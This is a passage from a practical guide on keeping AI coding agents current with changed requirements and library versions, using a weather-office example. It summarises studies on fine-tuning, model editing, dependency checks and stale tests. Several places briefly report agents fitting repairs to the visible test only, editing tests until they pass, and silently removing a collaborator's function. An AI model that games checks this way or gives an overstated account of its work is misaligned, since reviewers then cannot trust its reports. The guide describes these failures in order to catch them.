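The second sentence makes clear that the old treatment must be removed, because leftover behavior is a known failure. The agent can use the 24 readings as a test, and the last sentence states a requirement that still applies. The decision file should already contain the new rule by then, because Xu and Wu found that agents tend to follow an outdated file over the code.

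The staff should also tell the agent about a change as soon as they learn of it, even if the agent is in the middle of something. When Huang and colleagues made the change late in the schedule, GPT-6 Astra scored 20 points lower than when they made it early, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower. A few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, so earlier isn't always better, but waiting has no obvious advantage. If several requirements change at once, it is safer to send the changes one at a time and check the program after each.

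### What to recheck

After each change, the office should check every requirement in force, including those that seem unrelated. Testing only the new requirement would have missed the 76 cases in FeatureLoop where the agent met the new requirement but another was unmet.

The check should follow the user's path. The office should run the whole morning program on a file with one dead hour and look at the chart, because a test of the function that fills in readings would pass even if the charting code never called it. The office also has to update its old test, which still expects 23 readings.

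Old tests also can't protect work added after they were written. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, a collaborator added a function to Django while the agent was fixing a bug. The agent used the function at first and later removed it, and all 39 original tests still passed. Reading the lines the agent deleted would have revealed the removal. In a project the size of the office's, that takes a minute or two.

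### When to restart

The first correction is worth sending, but a second rarely helps. In FeatureLoop, 95 of the 733 failed stages recovered after one correction. Of the 638 that didn't, only 18 (3%) recovered after another. The remaining cases are harder, and a more informative message than the benchmark's might work better. Still, if the chart is wrong after one clear report, the staff should find out why, or have the agent reproduce the fault in front of them, before asking for another fix.

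Restarting can mean going back to earlier code or starting a new conversation with the current code. Going back makes most sense when the program no longer runs. A broken build or a crash was the main cause of failure in 69 FeatureLoop runs, and in 65 of those the final code met none of the requirements. In 59 of all the failed runs, the agent kept patching a program that was already broken. The office should save a commit whenever the program passes every check, so that it has a working version to go back to.

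Starting a new conversation makes more sense when the program runs but the agent keeps returning to the old rule. The best evidence comes from a further experiment by Huang and colleagues with five systems. They added a notice of the change, then an up-to-date view of the project, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the score by 6 to 9 points, to between 11% and 18%, and removing the old conversation accounted for the largest part of the gain in four of the five systems. They tested the removal only after the other two steps, so its effect alone is unknown. It's clear from the scores that neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 was among the five. Raising the token budget from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points.

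Shen and colleagues also report more dramatic figures, but these are weaker evidence. They gave agents the same rounds again, starting each round from a correct solution to all the earlier ones. Agents then passed 57% of the rounds they had failed with their own code, and more than 80% of those after round 12. However, a run in the main test ended at its first failure and scored zero for every later round. If those zeros count as failures, as the scoring implies, agents never attempted many of the late rounds they "failed". A real project also doesn't have a correct solution to restart from. Shen and colleagues suggest restarting as a possible remedy but didn't test it.

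The new conversation should begin with the rules in force and leave out the old discussion. It will lack anything useful the agent learned earlier, such as the fact that the sensor library uses −999 for a missing reading, so the staff should put facts like that in the opening message. If the agent makes the same mistake in a fresh conversation, the old discussion wasn't the cause, and the staff should check the code and the instruction file next.

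## Changing the model's weights instead of its context

The office could train the model further to store some facts in its weights instead of repeating them at the start of every conversation. Those facts would then affect every answer without taking up context. A team can do this with a model whose weights it can download, such as one of the Qwen models. With a closed model, the team depends on whatever training service the developer offers.

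### Full training and add-on weights

Continued training applies the original training process to recent code and documentation. Because any weight can change, it needs enough memory for all the weights plus several working numbers for each, and it produces a complete new copy of the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less memory because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a large matrix *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with

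*W* + *s* × *BA*

where *s* is a fixed scale, *B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. The team can keep this addition, called an adapter, in its own file and load a different one for each library or project.

### Documentation or worked examples

An early experiment showed that the choice of training text matters a great deal. For *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 Python functions and write 670 programming tasks that call for the changed functions. Because the changes were invented, no model could already know them. One change gives `numpy.argsort` a `reverse` parameter for sorting in descending order. A solution counts only if it passes the tests with the changed function and fails at least one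 with the original, which excludes programs that don't use the change.

They used LoRA to train three open models on one change at a time. These are the success rates on the first attempt:

| Model | No information | Documentation in context | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
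| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

Training on the documentation made almost no difference. This training makes a sentence about `reverse` more probable in text that resembles documentation, but it doesn't necessarily make `reverse=True` more probable in a program. Training on two solved tasks for each change worked far better, and it also worked better than having the documentation in the context.

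Some of that gain came from practice with this kind of task. In a smaller run, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 solved 2.6% of tasks before training, 9.6% after training only on examples of other changes, and 34.8% after the standard training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did better without any training, solving 58.7% with the documentation in its context.

Learning a single change could also damage unrelated abilities. After training on examples, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's score on HumanEval, a set of ordinary Python problems, fell from 67.1% to 37.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 39.8% to 17.0%. DeepSeek-Coder v1's score improved slightly.

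Newer results on the same benchmark show less damage but also a smaller gain. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, trained Qwen3-4B using LoRA with a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) fifty times smaller than in the earlier work. The model solved 17.7% of the tasks, against 15.4% with documentation in the context, and its HumanEval score fell from 62.8% to 58.5%. With their own training method, it solved 20.4% of the tasks and scored 59.2% on HumanEval.

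### Training on real changes

In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained five models, each with about 7 billion weights, on real changes to 220 functions and methods from six Python libraries, with ten examples for each function. The best training method raised the models' scores for filling in a call's parameters from 6–8 to 24–32, on a 100-point measure of textual overlap with the right answer.

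Recognizing the right call improved much less. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose correctly from four options 32.6% of the time before training and at most 37.9% afterwards, when guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy fell from 31% to below 8% because it stopped following the instructions for answering.

Ten examples per function were about enough, since twenty or fifty added little. But even ten can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues identified about 6,000 changes, and only 220 of the affected functions and methods had the 15 usable GitHub examples that the study needed for training and testing. A function that changed last month will usually have fewer, so a team would have to write examples or generate them with a model.

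### Editing single facts

Model editing tries to avoid the need for a training set by changing one association directly. ROME, a well-known method, treats a matrix inside the model as a lookup table. If the matrix *W* turns an internal signal *k* into the wrong output, ROME replaces it with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *v* is the desired output and *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, and ROME chooses *u* so that other common signals produce nearly the same output as before. For code, *k* represents the lines before a call and *v* leads to the new call. GRACE, another method, leaves the weights unchanged and stores corrections in a separate list, which it applies when the model's internal state closely matches a stored one.

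In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried ten methods on real deprecated functions, using three models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. An edit took one to 21 seconds on average, depending on the method, and fit on a single 24 GB graphics card. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder 3B named the right function after an edit and, for unrelated code, how often it still made the same call as before.

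| Method | Code used for the edit | Same code, reworded | Different code | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Replacement list | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

GRACE mostly memorized the code it had seen. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that focuses on the most important parts of the model, applied the change to different code but altered half of the unrelated calls. Lin and colleagues reduced that damage with AdaLoRA-L, which trains only the layers that matter for the target function but not for functions in general.

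The replacement list leaves the weights unchanged. A program finds deprecated names in the model's output, substitutes the new ones and has the model continue from there. Lin and colleagues prefer AdaLoRA-L because it avoids this second pass and gets parameters right more often. But its advantage in accuracy is clear only on code close to what the edit used. On the code used for the edit, AdaLoRA-L got the whole line right 63.9% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the list. On different code, the figures were 21.4% and 22.8%. For a function that has only been renamed, a list is simpler and probably better.

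A model can also pass a test even though the edit failed. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Fereidouni et al., 2025) applied seven editing methods to 140 invented changes, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple`. After edits with GRACE, CodeLlama solved 41% of one set of problems within five attempts, but it used the changed function correctly in only 13% and avoided the function in the other 28%. No method scored above 20% on problems that ruled out such workarounds, although there seem to have been only ten of those.

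Editing worked much worse when changes accumulated. After successive edits with four of the seven methods, none of the three models could solve even problems that didn't involve a changed function. One model wrote `def` over and over. Models edited with GRACE still solved between 81% and 95% of those problems, as expected from a method that leaves the weights alone.

### When the old version is still needed

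Later training can also undo earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues describe this with a margin:

*m* = log(probability of the new answer) − log(probability of the old answer)

Training on the new answer makes *m* positive. Later training on something else moves the same weights, and if *m* falls below zero, the old answer returns. In a test with facts instead of code, the old answer returned in 11% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for Qwen3-4B after ordinary LoRA training on a second set of facts. A method that also trains the model against the old answer and favors weights where small shifts have little effect cut these rates to 4% and 8%.

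Suppressing the old answer makes sense when a company has a new chief executive, but an old library version may still be in use. If the office trains its model to use the `bias` parameter from PyTorch 2.1, the model may add it to the forecasting program, which runs on 2.0.1 and would then crash. These experiments don't show how often that would happen, because they used unrelated problems, and Lin and colleagues excluded code that involved either the old function or its replacement.

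Keeping a separate adapter for each version would avoid the conflict. The agent's software would read the dependency file and load the matching adapter. But the team would have to train and test an adapter for every version in use, and projects combine versions of many libraries.

### Attaching versions to the training text

Another proposal is to label each piece of training code with its date or library versions. Let *x* be the surrounding code, *y* the next call and *v* the version. Without labels, a model learns roughly

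P(*y* | *x*) = sum over *v* of P(*v* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *v*)

This is an average over versions, weighted toward the common ones. If the training text were labeled by version, the model could learn P(*y* | *x*, *v*) for each version separately, and a version number in the request would clearly correspond to the text with that label.

Cipollone and colleagues call for training that teaches models to distinguish between library versions, but they didn't test it. Their benchmark shows how to get version labels by finding projects that pin a library to one version and tracing each call to the exact function in that version. Most code is harder to label. Wang and colleagues, for example, couldn't reliably tell which version their GitHub examples used, so they had a model rewrite each call for the old and new versions.

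Labels also wouldn't supply the missing examples for a new release or any information about releases after the cutoff. A good test would change only the label in a request and check whether the parameters in the model's answer change to match.

### Training a model to use update notes

Reinforcement learning can train the model to use facts that stay in its context. The model writes several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this with about 2,000 examples based on the release notes of data science libraries. The model received an update note and some old code, and had to write the new code. Invalid code scored −2, and valid code scored between −1.5 and 2 depending on its similarity to the right answer.

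They then tested the models on CodeUpdateArena with the update notes in the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 67.3% to 78.7%, slightly above the 75.7% scored by a model of the same family with 32 billion weights but without this training. Ordinary training on the same examples raised the score to only 69.4%. It also lowered the score on a harder version of HumanEval from 84.1% to 70.2%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 81.7%.

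These scores are much higher than those of Liu and colleagues partly because Wu and colleagues counted any program that passed the tests. By that measure, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 had already solved 46.8% of the tasks without any information about the changes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better programming in general. Still, the approach is promising because the team only has to supply the new note for each release instead of retraining the model.

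### How often a model would need updating

Training on the changes themselves has to keep up with them. Wang and colleagues counted 494 changed signatures in SciPy between versions 1.10.0 and 1.13.1, though any one project uses only a small part of the library. Suppose that *c* relevant changes arrive per day, the team starts a training run every *t* days, and preparing, training and testing the model take *d* days. On average, a change waits *t*/2 days for the next run and *d* days for the result. The average number of changes that the model in use hasn't learned is then

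*c* × (*t*/2 + *d*)

With three relevant changes a month (*c* = 0.1), monthly training and a week of work per run, the model lacks 0.1 × (15 + 7) = 2.2 changes on average. To bring this down to one, the team would have to start a run every six days, before the previous one had finished. These figures assume that every run teaches the model every change, which did not happen in any of the experiments.

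A project that pins its versions gets changes only when it upgrades, so an office that upgrades twice a year would need only two training runs a year. Each run would have to be finished by the day of the upgrade, whereas the upgrade itself updates the documentation in the installed package.

Training is even less suitable for a decision made this morning. When the newspaper asks for all 24 hours, someone at the office can write the new rule in a minute, and the agent needs nothing more. To train the model on it, the staff would have to write down the same rule, then turn it into examples, run the training and check the result. If the newspaper changed its mind again on Friday, they would have to retrain the model instead of editing a sentence.

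An adapter is easy to remove as a whole, but removing one fact from an adapter that holds hundreds usually means retraining it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, similarly notes that changes to weights can affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse than changes to notes and tools. The survey found that practical products favor parts that people can inspect and edit.

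### Large private codebases

Training makes the most sense for a large, stable private library that many people use every day. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with two recent public libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, that their models hadn't learned. Each model wrote its own training examples from the library's documentation, starting with simple tasks and combining them into harder ones. A program discarded examples that had invalid syntax or failed tests, and a model then rejected unrealistic or incorrect ones. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

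These are first-attempt success rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The documentation covered exactly the functions each task needed.

| | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.4% | 16.0% |
| Documentation in context | 52.6% | 25.0% |
| Training | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Both | 56.4% | 38.2% |

Across three models and two libraries, training beat this ideal documentation in five of six cases, and combining the two did best in all six. Training mostly preserved the models' general ability, though DeepSeek-Coder lost about six points on HumanEval in one case. But the models had to answer in one pass, and an agent that could run its code and read the errors might have made much better use of the documentation.

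Using a larger model is another option. Llama 3.1 70B solved 35.9% of the numba-cuda tasks with no help and 44.2% with documentation, compared with 38.2% for the small Qwen model with both documentation and training.

Zhang and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to send private code to an outside service. That is a good reason to run a model locally, but not to train it, because a local model can read documentation just as privately. Training also adds a privacy risk, because the adapter may reproduce private code for anyone who can use it, whereas a program that supplies files as context can leave out those the user isn't allowed to see.

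The saving in context can justify training at a large company. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading takes roughly two. If 20,000 examples average 500 tokens each, training on them once takes about as much computation as reading 30 million tokens, or 3,000 tokens of documentation in each of 10,000 requests. A hundred programmers who each make 50 requests a day would reach 10,000 in two days, while the weather office, at ten requests a day, would need almost three years. Generating the examples and testing the result also cost money, probably more than the training itself.

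A company considering this should first try the largest model it can run locally, giving it documentation and letting it run code. If that model still misuses the library, the company can train an adapter on part of the library and compare the model with and without the adapter on real tasks, including some that need an older version and some that don't use the library at all.

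## Checking the advice before it enters the project

Good documentation and an up-to-date decision record will prevent many mistakes, but some outdated advice will still get through. The project needs to check each change before accepting it, preferably starting with the quickest checks.

| Check | Effort | Outdated advice it catches | Outdated advice it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the version exist, install and still have support? | Seconds for the automatic part | Invented versions, and old ones that won't install | Old versions that still install |
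| Does it have known vulnerabilities? | Seconds, automatic | Releases with a published security flaw | Old code with no security flaw, and flaws nobody has reported |
| Does the code run against the installed version? | Minutes, if there are tests | Calls to removed functions and parameters | Old calls that still run |
| Does it meet the current requirements? | Minutes or hours of someone's time | Code written for a replaced rule | Anything nobody wrote down or thought to try |

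### Versions that don't exist or won't install

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the library versions that models choose on their own. Its benchmark, PinTrace, has 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow from 2020 to 2025. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question twice, once with each library's version in a comment beside its import line and once with a separate `requirements.txt`.

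With comments, about 11% of library references matched no published release, usually because the model had made up a plausible version number. For example, several models wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74.

A real version can also be too old to install. Python 3.12 removed `distutils`, a module that many older packages need during installation. On a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers installed and passed an automatic check of their library calls under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12, so the installation check has to use the project's own Python version. Running `pip install --dry-run -r requirements.txt` in the project's environment reports most such problems without changing it.

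Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* found a higher rate of invented versions. Of 36,870 upgrade recommendations from GPT-5, 27.8% named a version that didn't exist. The rate was 1.7% when GPT-5 stated high confidence and 47.4% when it stated low confidence. But it stated high confidence in fewer than 4% of cases, so a team couldn't rely on high-confidence answers alone.

Newer models invent fewer versions. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* tested seven models released up to February 2026, and the best invented about 6%. The newer models also advised keeping the current version about a third of the time, up from about 17% for earlier models. Sonatype presents this advice as a hidden risk, but by its own count 93% to 95% of it concerned versions without known vulnerabilities.

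Sonatype also gave GPT-5 Nano, a very small model, a tool for looking up live package data. On 397 difficult cases, 88.9% of the versions Nano recommended without the tool did not exist, compared with 6.8% with it. For Claude Opus 4.6 without the tool, the figure was 32.0%. Sonatype sells the service behind the tool, and it chose many of the cases because Nano had already failed on them. It didn't give the larger models the tool, so the test can't show that data matters more than model size. Nano's large improvement is still believable, because a model that can see a list of real versions is less likely to invent one. A free query to the package registry is enough to check whether a version exists.

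The registry is less useful for checking whether a library is still supported. It still offers cx-Oracle, a library for Oracle databases, although python-oracledb has replaced it. Someone has to check the library's own page or release history to learn that.

### Known vulnerabilities

A vulnerability scanner such as `pip-audit` compares a project's library versions with a public database of security flaws. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for the answers with version comments and found at least one version with a known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model. For every model, more than 60% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical.

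These figures overstate the models' share of the problem. When a model gave no version, the study used the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known flaws. In its `requirements.txt` files, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of library references, yet 28.1% of tasks counted as vulnerable. In the comments, it gave versions for 95% of references, and 46.2% of tasks counted as vulnerable. The difference of about 18 points is a rough but fairer estimate of the risk that GPT-5.4's own choices added. The study also included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a flaw in a library doesn't always affect the program that uses it.

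Even so, the models clearly tended to pick old releases. About 75% of the version labels for `requests`, a library for sending web requests, were 2.31.0, which has known vulnerabilities.

### Why a later cutoff doesn't solve this

Depending on the model, between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities in the chosen versions were public before the model's cutoff, so the cutoffs alone do not explain why the models chose those versions.

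The frequency of each version in the training text is a better explanation, as it was for outdated functions. Developers wrote `requests==2.31.0` in a great many dependency files before anyone reported its flaws, and most of those files stayed online unchanged. A later security notice is a different kind of text and does little to make that version less probable. The model may describe the flaw correctly when asked and still write the vulnerable version in a dependency file.

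The age of the chosen versions supports this explanation. GPT-5.4's median version came out about 16 months before its cutoff. Kimi-K2.5, with a cutoff of about April 2024, had a median version from July 2023. Qwen3.5-397B's cutoff was about 21 months later than Kimi's, but its median version was from June 2023. The cutoffs for Kimi and Qwen are uncertain because Wang and colleagues got them by asking the models, but an error of a few months wouldn't change the pattern.

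The questions may have contributed, since three-quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022 and old code in a question can prompt an old version. They can't be the whole explanation, because the median versions are newer than most of the questions. Comparing the versions chosen for old and new questions would show how much a question's age matters.

Telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities lowered the share of vulnerable tasks by at most 2.2 points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose by 4.3 points. Putting a safer version of each library in the prompt lowered the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. It also made the code more likely to work. On a separate set of tasks with tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 18.2% to 52.2%. A team should therefore have a program look up safer versions instead of asking the model to avoid vulnerable ones.

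### Dependency changes in real projects

Agents working in real projects choose vulnerable versions much less often than PinTrace might suggest. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in public pull requests. Of the versions that agents added or updated, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. These rates are low partly because they cover all kinds of libraries, including many with no recorded flaws.

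The agents' choices were also harder to repair. About 37% needed a new major version to remove the flaw, compared with 13% of people's choices. A major version often contains breaking changes, so the repair can again leave the project with functions the model doesn't know.

Overall, agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. This is weak evidence about skill, because the two groups probably did different work. Human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, while agent pull requests averaged fewer than two. The agents' changes may also be concentrated in a few large pull requests. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used the same collection and found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a dependency, although the two studies may have counted differently.

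More recent tests show that agents do well at declaring current versions of dependencies when they use the right command. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks that could call for a new dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it added the expected dependency, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. But neither agent did so in any Python or npm run, where they mostly used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which get the newest release from the registry.

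The worst results were for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs. It has no such command, so the agents typed version numbers from memory, and all 60 runs produced out-of-date versions. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

Sharma and colleagues also built a program, YUL, that checks each version before the agent can save it. If the version is outdated or doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and, where it can, suggests the latest release. This corrected 39 of Opus's 42 outdated runs and 52 of DeepSeek's 54. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection because it recommended a release newer than the model's training data. Opus never objected, probably because its agent program tells it to treat such messages as coming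 from the user. A team that adds a similar check should tell the agent about it in advance.

Requiring the newest release is too strict for many projects. YUL would reject the weather office's `scipy==1.11.4`, although the office has a reason to stay on that version. The newest release can also be malicious. In Sonatype's first study, GPT-5 recommended `color` 5.0.1 and `color-string` 2.1.1, which attackers had hijacked to steal cryptocurrency. The attack happened after GPT-5's cutoff, so the model may have guessed the next version numbers. A guessed version can therefore pass the first check and still be dangerous.

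For a new dependency, a more sensible rule is to choose the newest release that works with the project's other software versions, has no known vulnerability and has been public for at least several days. The delay gives other people time to discover an attack. If a release fixes a serious flaw in a version the project already uses, waiting may be riskier than updating immediately.

### Running the code against the installed version

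A security scanner won't flag `scipy.histogram`, because an outdated function isn't a security flaw. Finding that kind of mistake requires running the code with the library version the project uses.

GitChameleon 2.0, which Misra and colleagues published in July 2025, measured how much this helps. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between methods is still useful. The benchmark has 328 problems based on real breaking changes in 26 Python libraries. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, within the training period of most of the models, so the training data probably included the relevant information and the models had to apply it to the right version.

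Each problem has a short visible test and a larger set of hidden tests. A model may receive the error message from the visible test, but only the hidden tests determine the score. The large commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems without help. The table shows how some of the models did with retrieved documentation and, separately, with one error message and a second attempt.

| Model | No help | Documentation | Error feedback, hidden tests | Error feedback, visible test |
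|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% | 77.1% |

Error feedback helped all four more than documentation did. The comparison is biased toward feedback, though, because the search found only about half of the relevant documents, while the error message came from a test written for the exact change.

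Some of the repairs satisfied only the test that had failed. Before feedback, GPT-4.1 passed the visible test 49.1% of the time, almost the same as its hidden-test score. After feedback, its visible score rose by 27.7 points and its hidden score by only 14.9. The gap between the two scores widened for every model. So after an agent repairs a failure, a team should also run other tests, preferably including some whose results the agent hasn't seen.

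Misra and colleagues also gave agents a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could run code. They tested three models with three web-search tools each, and the sandbox raised the score in eight of the nine combinations. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 25.4% to 50.0%. But it had scored 49.1% when it answered directly, without search or a sandbox, so in that case running the code mostly made up for the drop in its score when it worked as a search agent.

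Current models would very likely score much higher. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% on SWE-bench Verified, and older models' scores on that benchmark correlated moderately with their scores on GitChameleon. The exact improvement is unknown because the project page for GitChameleon 2.0 still gives the 2025 results.

Running the code also misses outdated calls that still work, such as GPT-4o mini's use of `bw` in seaborn, unless a test rejects them. Few projects have tests like that, but many libraries issue a warning when a program uses something deprecated. Running the tests with Python's `-W error` option turns those warnings into errors, which the agent can see and fix. Some warnings will come from other libraries' code, so a team may have to exclude a few. The option can't help when a library changes a function's behavior without a warning.

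### When the tests are out of date

The last check is whether the change meets the current requirements. Tests can partly check this, but a test reflects what someone wanted when they wrote it. It may also be so specific that it rejects correct code, as OpenAI found with some SWE-bench tests.

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents find the tests that a code change affects. Its benchmark, TEBench, has 314 real changes from ten Java projects. The agent receives the new code with the old tests and must update the tests. An F1 score measures how closely the agent's choices match the developers' changes, combining the share of the developers' changes that the agent found with the share of the agent's changes that matched the developers'.

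| Kind of test | After the code change | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | It fails | 59.9% |
| Missing | No test covers the new behavior | 52.9% |
| Stale | It passes but no longer checks the behavior properly | 35.8% |

Seven combinations of agent program and model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, all had overall scores between 45.7% and 49.4%.

A change to jsoup, a library for processing web pages, shows why stale tests are hard to find. The developers altered 12 lines of code that control how the library indents its output. Three tests failed, and all three agents that Shang and colleagues examined in detail fixed them. Another test, `unwrap`, removes line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it still passed even though the layout had changed. The developers rewrote it to check the layout, but none of the agents did. One agent's record shows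 that it ran the tests, repaired the ones that failed, and stopped when they all passed and covered enough of the changed code. An agent that works this way rarely finds stale tests, because they don't fail.

The scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because a reasonable change counted as wrong if it differed from the developers' change. But the agents also edited too much, changing between three and four tests on average when only one needed changing.

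A simple program that listed every test connected to the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, while the agents found 42%. It also listed more than 39,000 tests that needed no change, or about 125 per task. That is too many to read in a large project, but the weather office could read all of its tests in a few minutes.

TEBench told the agents the new code was correct. In an ordinary project, a failing test may mean the code is wrong, and an agent that edits the test until it passes will hide the mistake. A reviewer should therefore review test changes separately and ask which decision justifies each new expected result.

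Outdated advice can also lead an agent to write code that follows a replaced rule. If the old test follows the same rule, everything passes and the agent has no reason to look further. TEBench doesn't cover this problem. The safest approach is to update the test from the decision record before asking for the code. The test should fail at first, which confirms that it can detect the old behavior.

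### One change through all four checks

Suppose that on Thursday the newspaper asks the office to send the chart to its server every morning. A staff member passes the request to the agent and also asks it to tidy the function that prepares the readings. The decision record contains Wednesday's rule about filling in missing hours, but nobody has copied the rule into AGENTS.md.

The agent adds `requests==2.31.0` to the dependency file and writes code to send the chart. The tidied function still leaves out missing hours and counts the readings with `scipy.histogram`. The agent reports that all the tests pass.

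1. **The version.** `requests` 2.31.0 is a real release, it installs on the office's computer, and its maintainers still publish updates to the library. The change passes.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** `pip-audit` reports known flaws in `requests` 2.31.0. The staff have the agent install a newer release with a package command, then run the scan again. The scan doesn't mention `scipy.histogram`.
3. **Running the code.** The office still has SciPy 1.11.4, where `scipy.histogram` works, so an ordinary run finds nothing wrong. With `-W error`, the tests stop at SciPy's deprecation warning. The staff also run them in a separate environment with the SciPy version they plan to adopt, and there the call fails completely. The agent replaces it with `numpy.histogram`, which works in both.
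4. **Requirements.** The old test still expects 23 readings for a day with one dead hour, and the agent's function returns 23. The decision record requires 24. The staff correct the test and see it fail, and the agent then changes the function to use the last reading before the gap.

The staff also run the whole morning program and look at the chart. The chart has to be ready by six, so they try the program with a server address that doesn't respond. The program hangs, because `requests` has no time limit unless the code sets one. No test covered this, and none of the automatic checks could have found it. The agent adds a time limit and changes the program to save the chart before trying to send it. Because the repairs changed both the code and a library version, the staff run the scan and all the tests again before accepting the change.
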